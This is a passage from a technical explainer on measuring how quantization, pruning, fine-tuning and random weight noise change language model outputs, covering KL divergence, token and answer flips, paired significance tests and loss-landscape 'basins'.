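Suppose that damage shifts every logit in proportion to a small number $\epsilon$. The margin is the difference between two logits, so it also shifts in proportion to $\epsilon$. KL is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so $\epsilon = 0$ is the bottom of a valley. Close to the bottom, the height grows with the square of the distance:

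$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p}(\Delta z)$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the shift in each logit, and the variance weights each shift by the token's original probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, narrowing the margin by 0.1 nats gives a KL of 0.0012 nats. Narrowing it by 0.2 nats gives 0.0049, about four times as much.

A token flips when its margin shifts towards the rival by more than the margin's own size. If small margins are about equally common at every size, doubling the shift doubles the number of positions that can flip. Flips therefore grow with $\epsilon$ and KL with $\epsilon^2$, which gives

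$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant for a given model and corpus. Only shifts towards the rival can cause a flip, and among positions with small margins these made up a median 50.4% of shifts, about what random noise would produce.

The measured exponents were close to one half, with averages ranging from 0.478 on real Wikipedia text to 0.529 on GSM8K. In 30 of 52 cases the difference from one half was too large to be chance. Felicio attributes the deviations to two opposing effects: larger margins between the top two tokens are rarer, which slows the growth of flips, and a third token sometimes overtakes both, which speeds it up. Within one model and corpus, perturbations with the same KL flipped about the same number of token choices, whatever their kind. Each kind stayed on average within 5.5% of the curve fitted to the others, and layer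 removal deviated most.

The relation holds up to a KL of about 0.25 nats. On the copies made by plain rounding, the median KL was 0.0009 nats at 8 bits per weight, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.340 at 3 bits. Above 1 nat, there were about 1.2 times as many flips per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as in the low range. At 2 bits, 94 to 100% of the tokens flipped, so the share could hardly rise further.

Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only halves the number of flips. Felicio checked this on versions of Google's Gemma-3 models that had been trained to prepare them for 4-bit rounding. Their KL was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of ordinary models rounded to the same format, but their flip rate was 0.55 to 0.77 times as high. An improvement looks larger when measured by KL than by token choices.

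### Why total variation is close to the flip rate

Across all 802 copies, the ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. No fitted constant is therefore needed to convert one to the other, and a total variation of 0.03 corresponds to a different token choice at roughly 3% of positions.

The reason is easiest to see when only two tokens compete. Suppose there are $\rho$ positions per nat of margin, as a share of the text, and damage shifts each margin by $\Delta$, up or down with equal chance. A position flips if its margin is smaller than $\Delta$ and the shift is downwards, so the flip rate is $\rho\Delta/2$. Every position, flipped or not, also moves some probability. At margin $g$ the amount is about $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)\Delta$, where $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is the probability of the leading token. Adding this up over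 all margins gives

$$\mathrm{TV} \approx \rho\Delta\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\sigma(-g)\,dg = \frac{\rho\Delta}{2}$$

which equals the flip rate. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, both are 1%.

Real text differs from this case in two ways. Large margins are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio. These effects largely cancel because both are stronger when the model is uncertain about the text. Felicio also simulated adding random noise to the original models' logits, matched to the KL of each altered copy, and predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3%.

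None of this guarantees a ratio near one. Felicio proves only that a token can't flip unless total variation at that position is at least half the gap in probability between the original model's top two tokens. This bound held at all 2.76 million flipped positions checked, but the copies typically had only 16% of the flips it allows.

The ratio does not hold when damage changes a model's confidence but not its rankings. In a two-way choice, halving the logits lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.75, which is a total variation of 0.15, but causes no flips. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found this kind of damage in Laya, a model of 421 million weights that gives a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. The median number of changed decisions per unit of total variation was 0.92 when they rounded its weights, close to Felicio's figure, but 0.07 when they deleted layers.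 Removing the top six layers made the probabilities much too flat but changed only 0.9% of decisions on familiar kinds of question.

Khan and Tiwari had predicted that the ratio for rounding would fall below 0.6 on exam questions unlike Laya's training data, but it rose to 1.83. They suspect near-ties are the cause, since 59% of those questions had a margin below one nat, compared with 4% of the familiar ones. They did not test this explanation.

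### Why average KL is hard to compare across texts

The constant $\kappa$ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across Felicio's 54 pairs of model and corpus. An average KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens had flipped. Even for a single model, $\kappa$ varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 across corpora.

Most of the variation comes from the order of two operations. Flips follow the square root of KL at each position, but reports average KL over positions before anyone takes the root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01 nats, while in another text 4% of tokens have 0.25 nats and the rest have none. The average is 0.01 nats in both. The average of the square roots is 0.10 in the first text and 0.02 in the second, so one would expect about a fifth as many flips there. Felicio expresses the unevenness as a ratio:

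$$J = \frac{\text{average of } \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\text{average of } \mathrm{KL}_t}}$$

$J$ equals 1 when every token has the same KL and falls as the change concentrates on fewer tokens. It was 0.38 on GSM8K, where models are nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text. Differences in $J$ accounted for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the conversion from KL to flips. Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the change at each token.

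Felicio took pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with more flips also had the higher KL. It did not in 0.2% of pairs from the same model and corpus, and in 10.8% of pairs from different models and corpora. Total variation got the order wrong in 1.3% of the pairs from different models and corpora. KL is therefore sound for ranking copies within one report but poor for comparing reports.

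Different ways of calculating KL can also make figures hard to compare. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives a median KL of 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit quantization, 0.40 for fine-tuning and 2.2 for random pairs of models of any type. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is roughly 1.2 nats per token, over a thousand times Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding. The studies used different models, texts and rounding methods, but much of the gap probably comes from how KL was estimated. Kishino and colleagues infer it from differences in the log-probabilities of 10,000 whole texts instead of comparing the distributions token by token.

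### Tests with predictions fixed in advance

Felicio developed most of the analyses as the results came in, which makes it easier to find a pattern that won't hold elsewhere. Felicio therefore registered five predictions before generating a new corpus of Python programs, then tested the predictions on eight of the original models.

| Prediction for the code corpus | Models that passed |
|---|---|
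| Flips grow with KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Median flips per unit of total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Average TV is 0.44 to 0.51 times the average of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}$ | 4 of 8 |
| $J$ predicts the constant $\kappa$ to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of perturbation stays within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The tolerance for total variation was generous, but the ratios lay between 0.98 and 1.05. The failure in the last row is real, since some kinds of perturbation were as much as 43% off the curve, but it is less serious than it looks because only 38% of the original cases would have passed the same test. Felicio repeated the comparison with total variation, which was not part of the registered plan, and the median deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7%.

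A further registered test used three new models on four corpora. The square-root relation held in all 12 cases. Of 38 compressed copies that were publicly released or ran on compression software that people actually use, 37 had a ratio of flips to total variation within the expected band. But on code the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Felicio also used each model's ratio on one corpus to predict its flips on another. The median errors were 9.5 to 15.6% with total variation and 34 to 53% with KL. The error with total variation exceeded the registered limit of 10% for one model.

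Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general, and warns that the conversion has to be checked there. The explanation for a ratio near one assumes that damage moves logits much as random noise does, which is not necessarily true of fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL. The distributions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after one training method and more than 98% after another. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, changed many more positions. If the few altered positions account for nearly all of the KL, a conversion constant measured on rounding will probably overestimate the number of flips.

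The same experiments also tested how much those few positions affect accuracy. The researchers let the original model write solutions to competition problems but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back to 8%.

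### Changed choices and lost ability

Distance from the original model's output probabilities can identify badly damaged models. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a model for writing code. Versions with higher KL tended to have lower average benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the originals, however, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. Perplexity and the share of unchanged top token choices were no better for ranking these versions.

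The researchers chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation would not be significant, so that result is partly circular. They found similar results when they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, though this also leaves little variation in scores to predict. KL was still related to how many benchmark verdicts changed, but only weakly to whether the changes were for the better.

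Helcig and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL among copies close to the original. Both findings can hold if the decline is too small for a benchmark to rank similar copies reliably. Flips grow with the square root of KL, so they become noticeable well before a decline proportional to KL does. A plausible reason for the small decline is that early flips help nearly as often as they hurt, though neither group tested this. Gains and losses nearly balanced on Khan and Tiwari's exam questions, where rounding to 4 bits changed 171 of 800 decisions. Of these, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong option to another.

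A large total variation can also barely change accuracy. Qamar and colleagues rounded the Teuken-7B model to 4 bits and measured a total variation of 0.56 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%. They measured total variation over the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt but computed accuracy by comparing the listed answers, so much of the change may have been in tokens that did not affect the score.

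Flips within a written solution also differ in how much they affect the result. *Precision on Demand* (2026) points out that numbers and operators are the tokens that change it directly. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) lists the 50 tokens with the lowest average KL under quantization, which are mostly digits, mathematical symbols and formatting marks. An average over all tokens can therefore overstate how much the arithmetic changes.

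Felicio compares two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same token flip rate. One was made by magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, and the other by Wanda. Cheng and colleagues describe Wanda as multiplying each weight's size by the strength of the input it receives and removing the weights with the lowest products. Magnitude pruning lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K by 33.3 points, while Wanda pruning raised it by 4.8 points. This is one model on one benchmark, but it is enough to rule out a fixed conversion from token flips to lost accuracy.

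## Counting answers gained and lost, item by item

Clef is a model with 27 billion weights that picks one option from a fixed list, for example to decide what a bank customer is asking for. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared the original with a 4-bit copy on 31,275 public questions. The copy got only six fewer right, a drop in accuracy of 0.02 percentage points. But it got 436 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 430 right that the original had missed.

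To find this out, an evaluator has to run both models on the same items and sort the items into four groups:

| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | kept | lost |
| **Original wrong** | gained | still wrong |

If $b$ items out of $N$ are lost and $c$ are gained, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N}$$

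An answer flip is an item whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Clef's flip rate was 2.8%. Its answers to about 135 other questions changed from one wrong option to another, which affects neither the flip rate nor accuracy.

### Answer flips in compressed models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the practice of counting answer flips in compressed language models. The researchers applied six quantization schemes to chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi, with 6 to 70 billion weights. On seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but as many as 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only GPTQ at 8 bits caused almost no flips. Pruning had a similar effect. As the researchers removed more layers from the 13-billion-weight Llama, the flip rate rose almost linearly while MMLU accuracy barely changed.

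Harder benchmarks had more flips. One 4-bit method flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU and 3 to 6% on PIQA. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, the same method and its 8-bit version flipped 12 to 30% of answers.

Dutta and colleagues also computed each compressed model's KL divergence from the original model over the tokens of the answer options. On MMLU, ranking the compressed models by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flip rate, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Rank correlation depends only on order, not on the shape of the curve relating the two measures, so this result is consistent with token flips growing as the square root of KL divergence.

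Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer on a four-option exam can change to any of three others, only one of which is right. This happens because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so damage changes those answers more often. On MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama-2-70B's top two options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. The 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

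On a 1,000-question test with 600 right answers, those rates would give 30 losses and 53 changes among the 400 wrong answers. If a third of the 53 changed to the right option, there would be 18 gains, and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues report that the share is usually above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. A share of one half would give 26 gains, and accuracy would fall by 0.4 points. The explanation accounts for gains and losses of similar size, but they need not be equal.

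Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. On Wikipedia text, the compressed models gave some tokens a higher probability than the original model did and others a lower one. The differences in log-probability looked roughly symmetric, so they would largely cancel in the average.

It is less certain whether flips make a model worse to use. The researchers had GPT-4 grade the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. All six compressed copies of Llama-2-70B scored lower than the original, at 6.80 to 7.23 out of 10 against 7.43. But one 8-bit copy of the 13-billion-weight model scored higher than its original, at 6.86 against 6.52, even though it had changed 9.3% of the original's right answers on MMLU and 17.2% of its wrong ones. The researchers attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading. If so, noise could also explain some of the falls. They describe flips as a warning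 that a model behaves differently, which may or may not make its work visibly worse.

### Flips in a model that nobody has changed

A model can also give different answers when its weights stay the same. Computers round intermediate results, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the hardware and on which requests they process together. The last digits of a logit can therefore differ from run to run, which can change the answer when the top two logits are nearly equal.

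In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured how often verdicts on 25,282 benchmark items flip between right and wrong when the model is unchanged. Repeating the same command with Llama-3.1-8B flipped 1.3% of the verdicts. Changing the software, the number of processors or the type of processor flipped 2.4 to 2.8%. Accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points in any of these runs. Part of any flip rate may therefore have nothing to do with compression, which Dutta and colleagues did not take into account.

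Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, separated the effect of request order from that of lower precision, using a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and 3,380 items. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72% of the verdicts. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits flipped 3.36%. Compared with one run of the original, 63 items changed from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. Rane then repeated the tests with software that keeps the arithmetic for each request independent of the others. Reordering no longer changed any tokens, but the 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of the verdicts, entirely because of its lower precision.

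Compression to 4 bits generally changes more answers than this background variation does. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested Clef and a smaller relative on 2,400 questions and counted every changed choice, including changes between wrong options. Restarts and changes of software or batch size altered at most 0.92% of choices, while compression altered 0.88 to 2.12% at 8 bits and 3.50 to 5.79% at 4 bits. A flip rate of 1% in an 8-bit copy is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has also run the original twice. Even two runs may not be enough, because the number of flips between two identical runs in Rane's experiment ranged from 25 to 62, and an automatic check that relied on the pair with the fewest flips rejected an unchanged model.

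A high flip rate also doesn't show whether a model lost more answers than it gained. Kübler and colleagues tested one 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had a flip rate of 8.7% and no loss of accuracy. Another had a flip rate of 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, which means that about 54% of its flips were losses. They argue that evaluators should test whether more than half of the flips are losses, since the flip rate alone can't distinguish the two copies.

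Later work has confirmed that flips concentrate on items with small margins. In Rane's data, 70% of the flips caused by settings that should make no difference were in the tenth of the items with the smallest margins. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reward models, which score other models' answers. At least 88.9% of the flips were in comparisons whose original margin was less than twice the typical disturbance from quantization. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found more flips among uncertain answers to questions that test for bias.

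### Lucky guesses

Guessing on multiple-choice items produces false losses and false gains, even when a model has neither forgotten nor learned anything. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option exam and guesses at random before and after fine-tuning. On average, it will be right the first time and wrong the second on $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac34$, or 18.75%, of the items, and the reverse will happen equally often. On yes/no questions, each figure is 25%.

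Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among $k$ options. For every lucky guess there are then $k-1$ unlucky ones. If the accuracy is $A$, lucky guesses make up $(1-A)/(k-1)$ of all items, and subtracting them leaves the share that the model knows:

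$$A_{\text{known}} = A - \frac{1-A}{k-1} = \frac{kA-1}{k-1}$$

This is the usual chance correction. It turns 70% on a four-option exam into 60%, and 25% into zero.

To correct the losses, the researchers multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it. With accuracy $A_0$ before and $A_1$ after, and $F$ as the share of items lost,

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-A_0)(1-A_1)}{k-1}, \qquad F_{\text{adjusted}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

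The expected number of false gains is the same, so the same amount comes off the gains. If accuracy on a four-option exam falls from 80% to 70% and no items are gained, the raw loss is 10% and the expected false loss is 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper says about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.)

The formula treats a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it as independent, which is doubtful because a model that had to guess an item before training probably still has to guess it afterward. Suppose the model knows the same 60% of a four-option exam before and after, and guesses afresh on the other 40%. Its accuracy is 70% both times, and guessing alone turns right answers into wrong ones on $0.40 \times 0.1875$, or 7.5%, of the items. The formula subtracts only 3%, so it would count the remaining 4.5% as forgetting although the model has forgotten nothing. The formula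 can also subtract too much, because a model that doesn't know an answer may keep choosing the same wrong option instead of guessing afresh.

As a check, Harmon and colleagues counted only the changes that appeared in two runs with different random seeds. These counts correlated strongly with the adjusted counts across benchmarks. This supports using the adjusted counts to compare models, but it is weaker evidence that their absolute level is right.

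### Gains and losses after post-training

Post-training is any training that follows a model's original training on general text. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after some form of it, on 18 public benchmarks that they divided into about 100 parts. The models wrote out their reasoning, up to 32,768 tokens for most of them, and sampled their answers at random. The researchers ran every benchmark with at least three seeds. Some of the adjusted totals, as a percentage of items, were:

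| Model after training | Type of training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | following instructions | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | following instructions | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | further training on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| QwQ 32B | reasoning | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| LIMO v1 32B | reasoning, on a small dataset | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| OpenMath2 8B | mathematics, on a large dataset | 28.8 | 4.2 |

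The Llama model's net gain was only 0.6 points, but its abilities shifted a great deal. On questions about sports and films, it lost 25.3% of items and gained 3.9%. In multiple-choice mathematics, it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. Within a model family, larger models generally lost less, and training on a narrow subject generally caused more loss than training on a mixture. The researchers regard losses of 10 to 20% as moderate, and conclude that common forms of post-training cause far less forgetting than earlier experiments on sequential training suggested.

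Some of these changes reflect how the models answered. The original models saw worked examples in the prompt, while the instruction-trained ones mostly got written directions, and the researchers attribute much of the gain from training to better instruction-following. Losses can also be misleading, because models trained on code sometimes put the right answer inside a program, where a simple grader couldn't find it. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to extract such answers, but caution that an item counted as forgotten may still be within the model's knowledge.

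### The smallest change in accuracy that a test can detect

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so its scores would vary somewhat with a different sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. For $n$ independent items and accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 70% of 1,000 items correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 points in each direction. If a changed model scores 68% on a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so the 2-point drop could easily be due to chance.

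Running both models on the same items gives a more precise comparison, because items that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. The paired standard error depends almost entirely on the flips:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]}$$

If a model loses 60 items and gains 40 out of 1,000, its score falls by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.0. This is borderline evidence of real damage. If losses and gains were equally likely, 60 or more of the 100 changed items would be losses in 2.8% of cases. McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend, makes this comparison between losses and gains.

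The same fall can be clear or undetectable, depending on how many flips there are:

| Items lost | Items gained | Fall in accuracy (points) | Paired standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 260 | 240 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

An evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 2.8 standard errors. With a flip rate of 10%, that is a fall of 2.8 points on a benchmark of 1,000 items. Detecting a 1-point fall with the same probability takes about 7,850 items, and many benchmarks are far smaller.

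Kübler and colleagues report detecting a fall of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight Llama with an 8-bit KV cache, using 20,282 items. The test on all items together gave a p-value of 0.025, which is modest evidence because they ran three tests on each of more than a dozen copies. The evidence for a fall of 0.79 points in the smaller Llama is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.00002. They also show that items whose verdict never changes contribute nothing to such a test. On a 12,032-question exam, 5,604 items never changed verdict in ten randomly sampled runs of the original model. Dropping those items still left 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by the 8-bit cache.

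These formulas assume independent items. When several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with such groups of questions, Miller found that allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large. The formulas also leave out variation from training itself. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of models with a billion weights. When a single fine-tuned version is compared with the original, part of the difference may therefore come from where training happened to stop.

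### Why loss detects smaller changes

Loss reflects changes too small to alter most verdicts, and averaging over many tokens makes those changes detectable. Suppose compression raises the loss by an average of 0.01 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, the standard error is about 0.001 nats, a tenth of the rise. Tokens in the same document are correlated, but even if that tripled the standard error, the rise would be easy to detect. By contrast, if a 1,000-item benchmark had a density of 100 items per nat at margins near zero, lowering every margin by 0.01 nats would flip only one item.

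Scoring multiple-choice items by the probability of the right option, instead of grading a single sampled answer, similarly reduces the variance of the average score. In an example from Miller where these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance falls by two thirds.

Heineman and colleagues tested the advantage of loss on models in training. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores and its noise as the variation between late versions of one model, each divided by the average score. Replacing the usual score with the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, raised the ratio of signal to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. They also used models with 150 million weights to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-weight model. On a set of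 competition math problems, exact-match scores predicted the better dataset 51% of the time, which is near chance, and loss predicted it 90% of the time.

The comparison favors loss partly because small models solve so few of these problems that their success rates contain little information. The comparison also judges each measure by how well it predicts itself at a larger scale, so a high ratio doesn't show that loss predicts task success. But on PIQA, loss was slightly worse at picking the better dataset, and on the reading test SQuAD, using loss raised the error in forecasting a larger model's result from 7.6% to 27.8%.

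With enough text, an evaluator can detect a change in loss that nobody would notice in use. Halving all the logits, for instance, can raise the loss considerably without changing any greedy choice. Similarly, even a fall of 0.1 points on a benchmark is statistically significant if there are enough items. A significance test therefore can't show whether a copy is good enough. Rane recommends setting a tolerance in advance and checking that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. The 8-bit KV cache passed this check with a tolerance of one point, because the 90% interval for its change in accuracy ran from −0.37 to +0.63 points.

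The right tolerance depends on the use, and for some uses a limit on accuracy loss is the wrong criterion. The 95% interval for the change in average accuracy of the 4-bit copy of Clef ran from −0.20 to +0.16 points, so any fall is probably very small. But an operator who had approved the original's decisions one by one would have to review about 1,000 of them again.

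## Adding random noise to the weights: what each measure shows

By varying the amount of random noise added to a model's weights, researchers can produce a series of copies, from nearly unharmed to useless, and compare how loss and task success change across them. Compressing a model to 4 bits produces only one damaged copy. Unlike fine-tuning, noise also isn't designed to favour one skill over another.

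### How to draw a surface

The researcher picks a random direction $\delta$, makes copies of the model with weights $\theta + \alpha\delta$ for a series of values of $\alpha$, scores each copy and plots the scores against $\alpha$. The curve is a slice through the likelihood surface if the score is loss, or through the success surface if the score is the share of correct answers. Adding a second direction gives a surface plot instead of a curve. Researchers often call all of these plots "loss landscapes", even when they show benchmark scores.

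In a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. For seven billion weights, the typical cosine of the angle between them is about 0.00001. A random direction is also nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance, such as the direction of fine-tuning, so a random slice gives little information about what happens along that chosen direction.

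The researcher also has to decide how long one step is. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, scale the random numbers separately for each layer $i$ of the network:

$$\hat{\delta}_i = \frac{\delta_i}{\lVert \delta_i \rVert}\,\lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise vector is then a tenth as long as the layer's weight vector. This scaling makes networks easier to compare. In some networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. Noise of a fixed size would then do different amounts of harm to two networks that behave identically.

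In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead add noise of the same absolute size to every weight, so $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Dividing $\alpha$ by the typical size of a layer's weights converts it to Peng and colleagues' scale. A step of 0.006 corresponds to 0.3 on that scale if the typical size is 0.02, but to 0.15 if it is 0.04. Because this size differs between layers, no single factor converts one study's steps into the other's.

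A third option is to multiply each weight by $1 + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve. Large weights then receive more noise than small ones, but the total length of the noise is about $\sigma$ times that of the layer's weights. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses this method partly because it degrades models gradually, which gives smooth curves, whereas setting internal activity to zero tends to cause sudden failure. Because the method was chosen partly for this reason, its smooth curves are weak evidence that models fail gradually in general.

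Calculus gives a prediction for the likelihood surface. For small steps with noise of equal size in every weight, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta + \alpha\delta)\right] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

The slope of the loss surface cancels out on average because a random step is as likely to go uphill as downhill. The rise in loss then comes from the curvature, so doubling the step quadruples the rise. The loss therefore forms a rounded bowl with no flat floor or sharp edge. Chen and colleagues found that loss rose smoothly when they added noise to a small model the size of GPT-2.

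### A basin for refusals and a slope for exam questions

Peng and colleagues studied four chat models with seven or eight billion weights, all trained to refuse harmful requests. They moved each model from $\alpha = -0.5$ to $0.5$ in 20 steps and gave every copy 80 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained certain stock refusal phrases.

The models kept refusing when their weights were close to the original ones. Beyond a certain distance they stopped, and the researchers describe the change as steep as a step function. They named the flat region around the original weights a safety basin. The basin also appeared when they used a language model as the judge and a different set of requests. LLaMA2-13B-chat had a wider basin than LLaMA2-7B-chat.

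Peng and colleagues also tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, high school US history and US foreign policy) to see whether other abilities behave in the same way as safety. The scores changed gradually, with a different shape for each subject, so they concluded that basins are unique to safety. This test used one model and one random direction. The abstract algebra curve had another peak at $\alpha = 0.2$, and the foreign policy score was slightly higher at 0.15 than at the original weights. Small bumps in these two curves may be due to chance, because each subject has only 100 test questions, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points at an accuracy of 30%.

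### Basins for mathematics and code

Chen and colleagues concluded instead that mathematics, coding and general knowledge have basins too. They describe a basin as a region inside which models "perform nearly identically" and outside which models lose all their capabilities. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and its MMLU score at 0.76 up to a step of 0.0015.

The coding score fits the description less well. It fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at a step of 0.004, then to 0.11 at 0.0055 and 0 at 0.006. The collapse is steep, but the region before it is not flat, because the model had already lost 14 points there. Chen and colleagues also rescale their plots, which affects how wide or flat a basin looks, so the scores at particular steps are a better guide than the plots.

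They found that larger models tolerate more noise, in line with Peng and colleagues' result for LLaMA2. The size of the difference depends on whether noise is measured in absolute terms or relative to the weights. If a larger model's weights are typically smaller, the same absolute noise is larger in proportion to them, so a comparison in absolute terms understates the model's tolerance. The comparison overstates it if the weights are larger.

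### Does the scoring explain the disagreement?

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how Peng and colleagues scored their models. They say Peng and colleagues used likelihoods, which change gradually, while scores for generated answers stay the same until the model breaks down.

Likelihood scoring is at best an incomplete explanation for the smooth curve. Peng and colleagues report in their appendix on capability that they put five worked examples in the prompt, but they don't report how they scored the answers and never mention likelihood there. They may well have compared the probabilities of the four option letters, a common way to run MMLU, but that method still scores each item 0 or 1. Likelihood scoring would produce a smooth curve by itself only if they had plotted the likelihoods, and they plotted a capability score.

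The different step sizes could account for part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues used twenty steps from −0.5 to 0.5, so their points are 0.05 apart. If Qwen's weights have a typical size of 0.02, the range in which its MMLU score stayed constant extends to 0.075 on their scale. A plateau of that width would contain only about three points in their plot and would be easy to miss among the fluctuations of a 100-question test. The models also differ, since LLaMA2-7B-chat is older and weaker than Qwen2.5-7B and probably answers more exam questions by a narrow margin.

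### Whether a threshold is enough to produce a basin

Success can stay flat and then collapse when damage lowers every margin by the same amount, as in the earlier example of two-way choices. Random noise instead moves some margins up and others down. Suppose that it shifts an item's margin $m$ by a random amount with a standard deviation of $s$. The item stays correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

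where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations. With a margin of 4 nats, the probability is 0.98 at $s = 2$ and 0.84 at $s = 4$. For small steps, $s$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

The next table applies the formula to three imaginary benchmarks. The first has two-way choices, all with a margin of 4 nats. In the second, half of the choices have a margin of 1 nat and the other half 7, so the average is again 4. The third requires written answers of 100 tokens, and an answer counts only if every token is right. Each token's margin is 4 nats and shifts independently of the others. The loss in the second column is for the first benchmark.

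| Noise $s$ (nats) | Loss, equal margins (nats) | Success, equal margins | Success, mixed margins | Success, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
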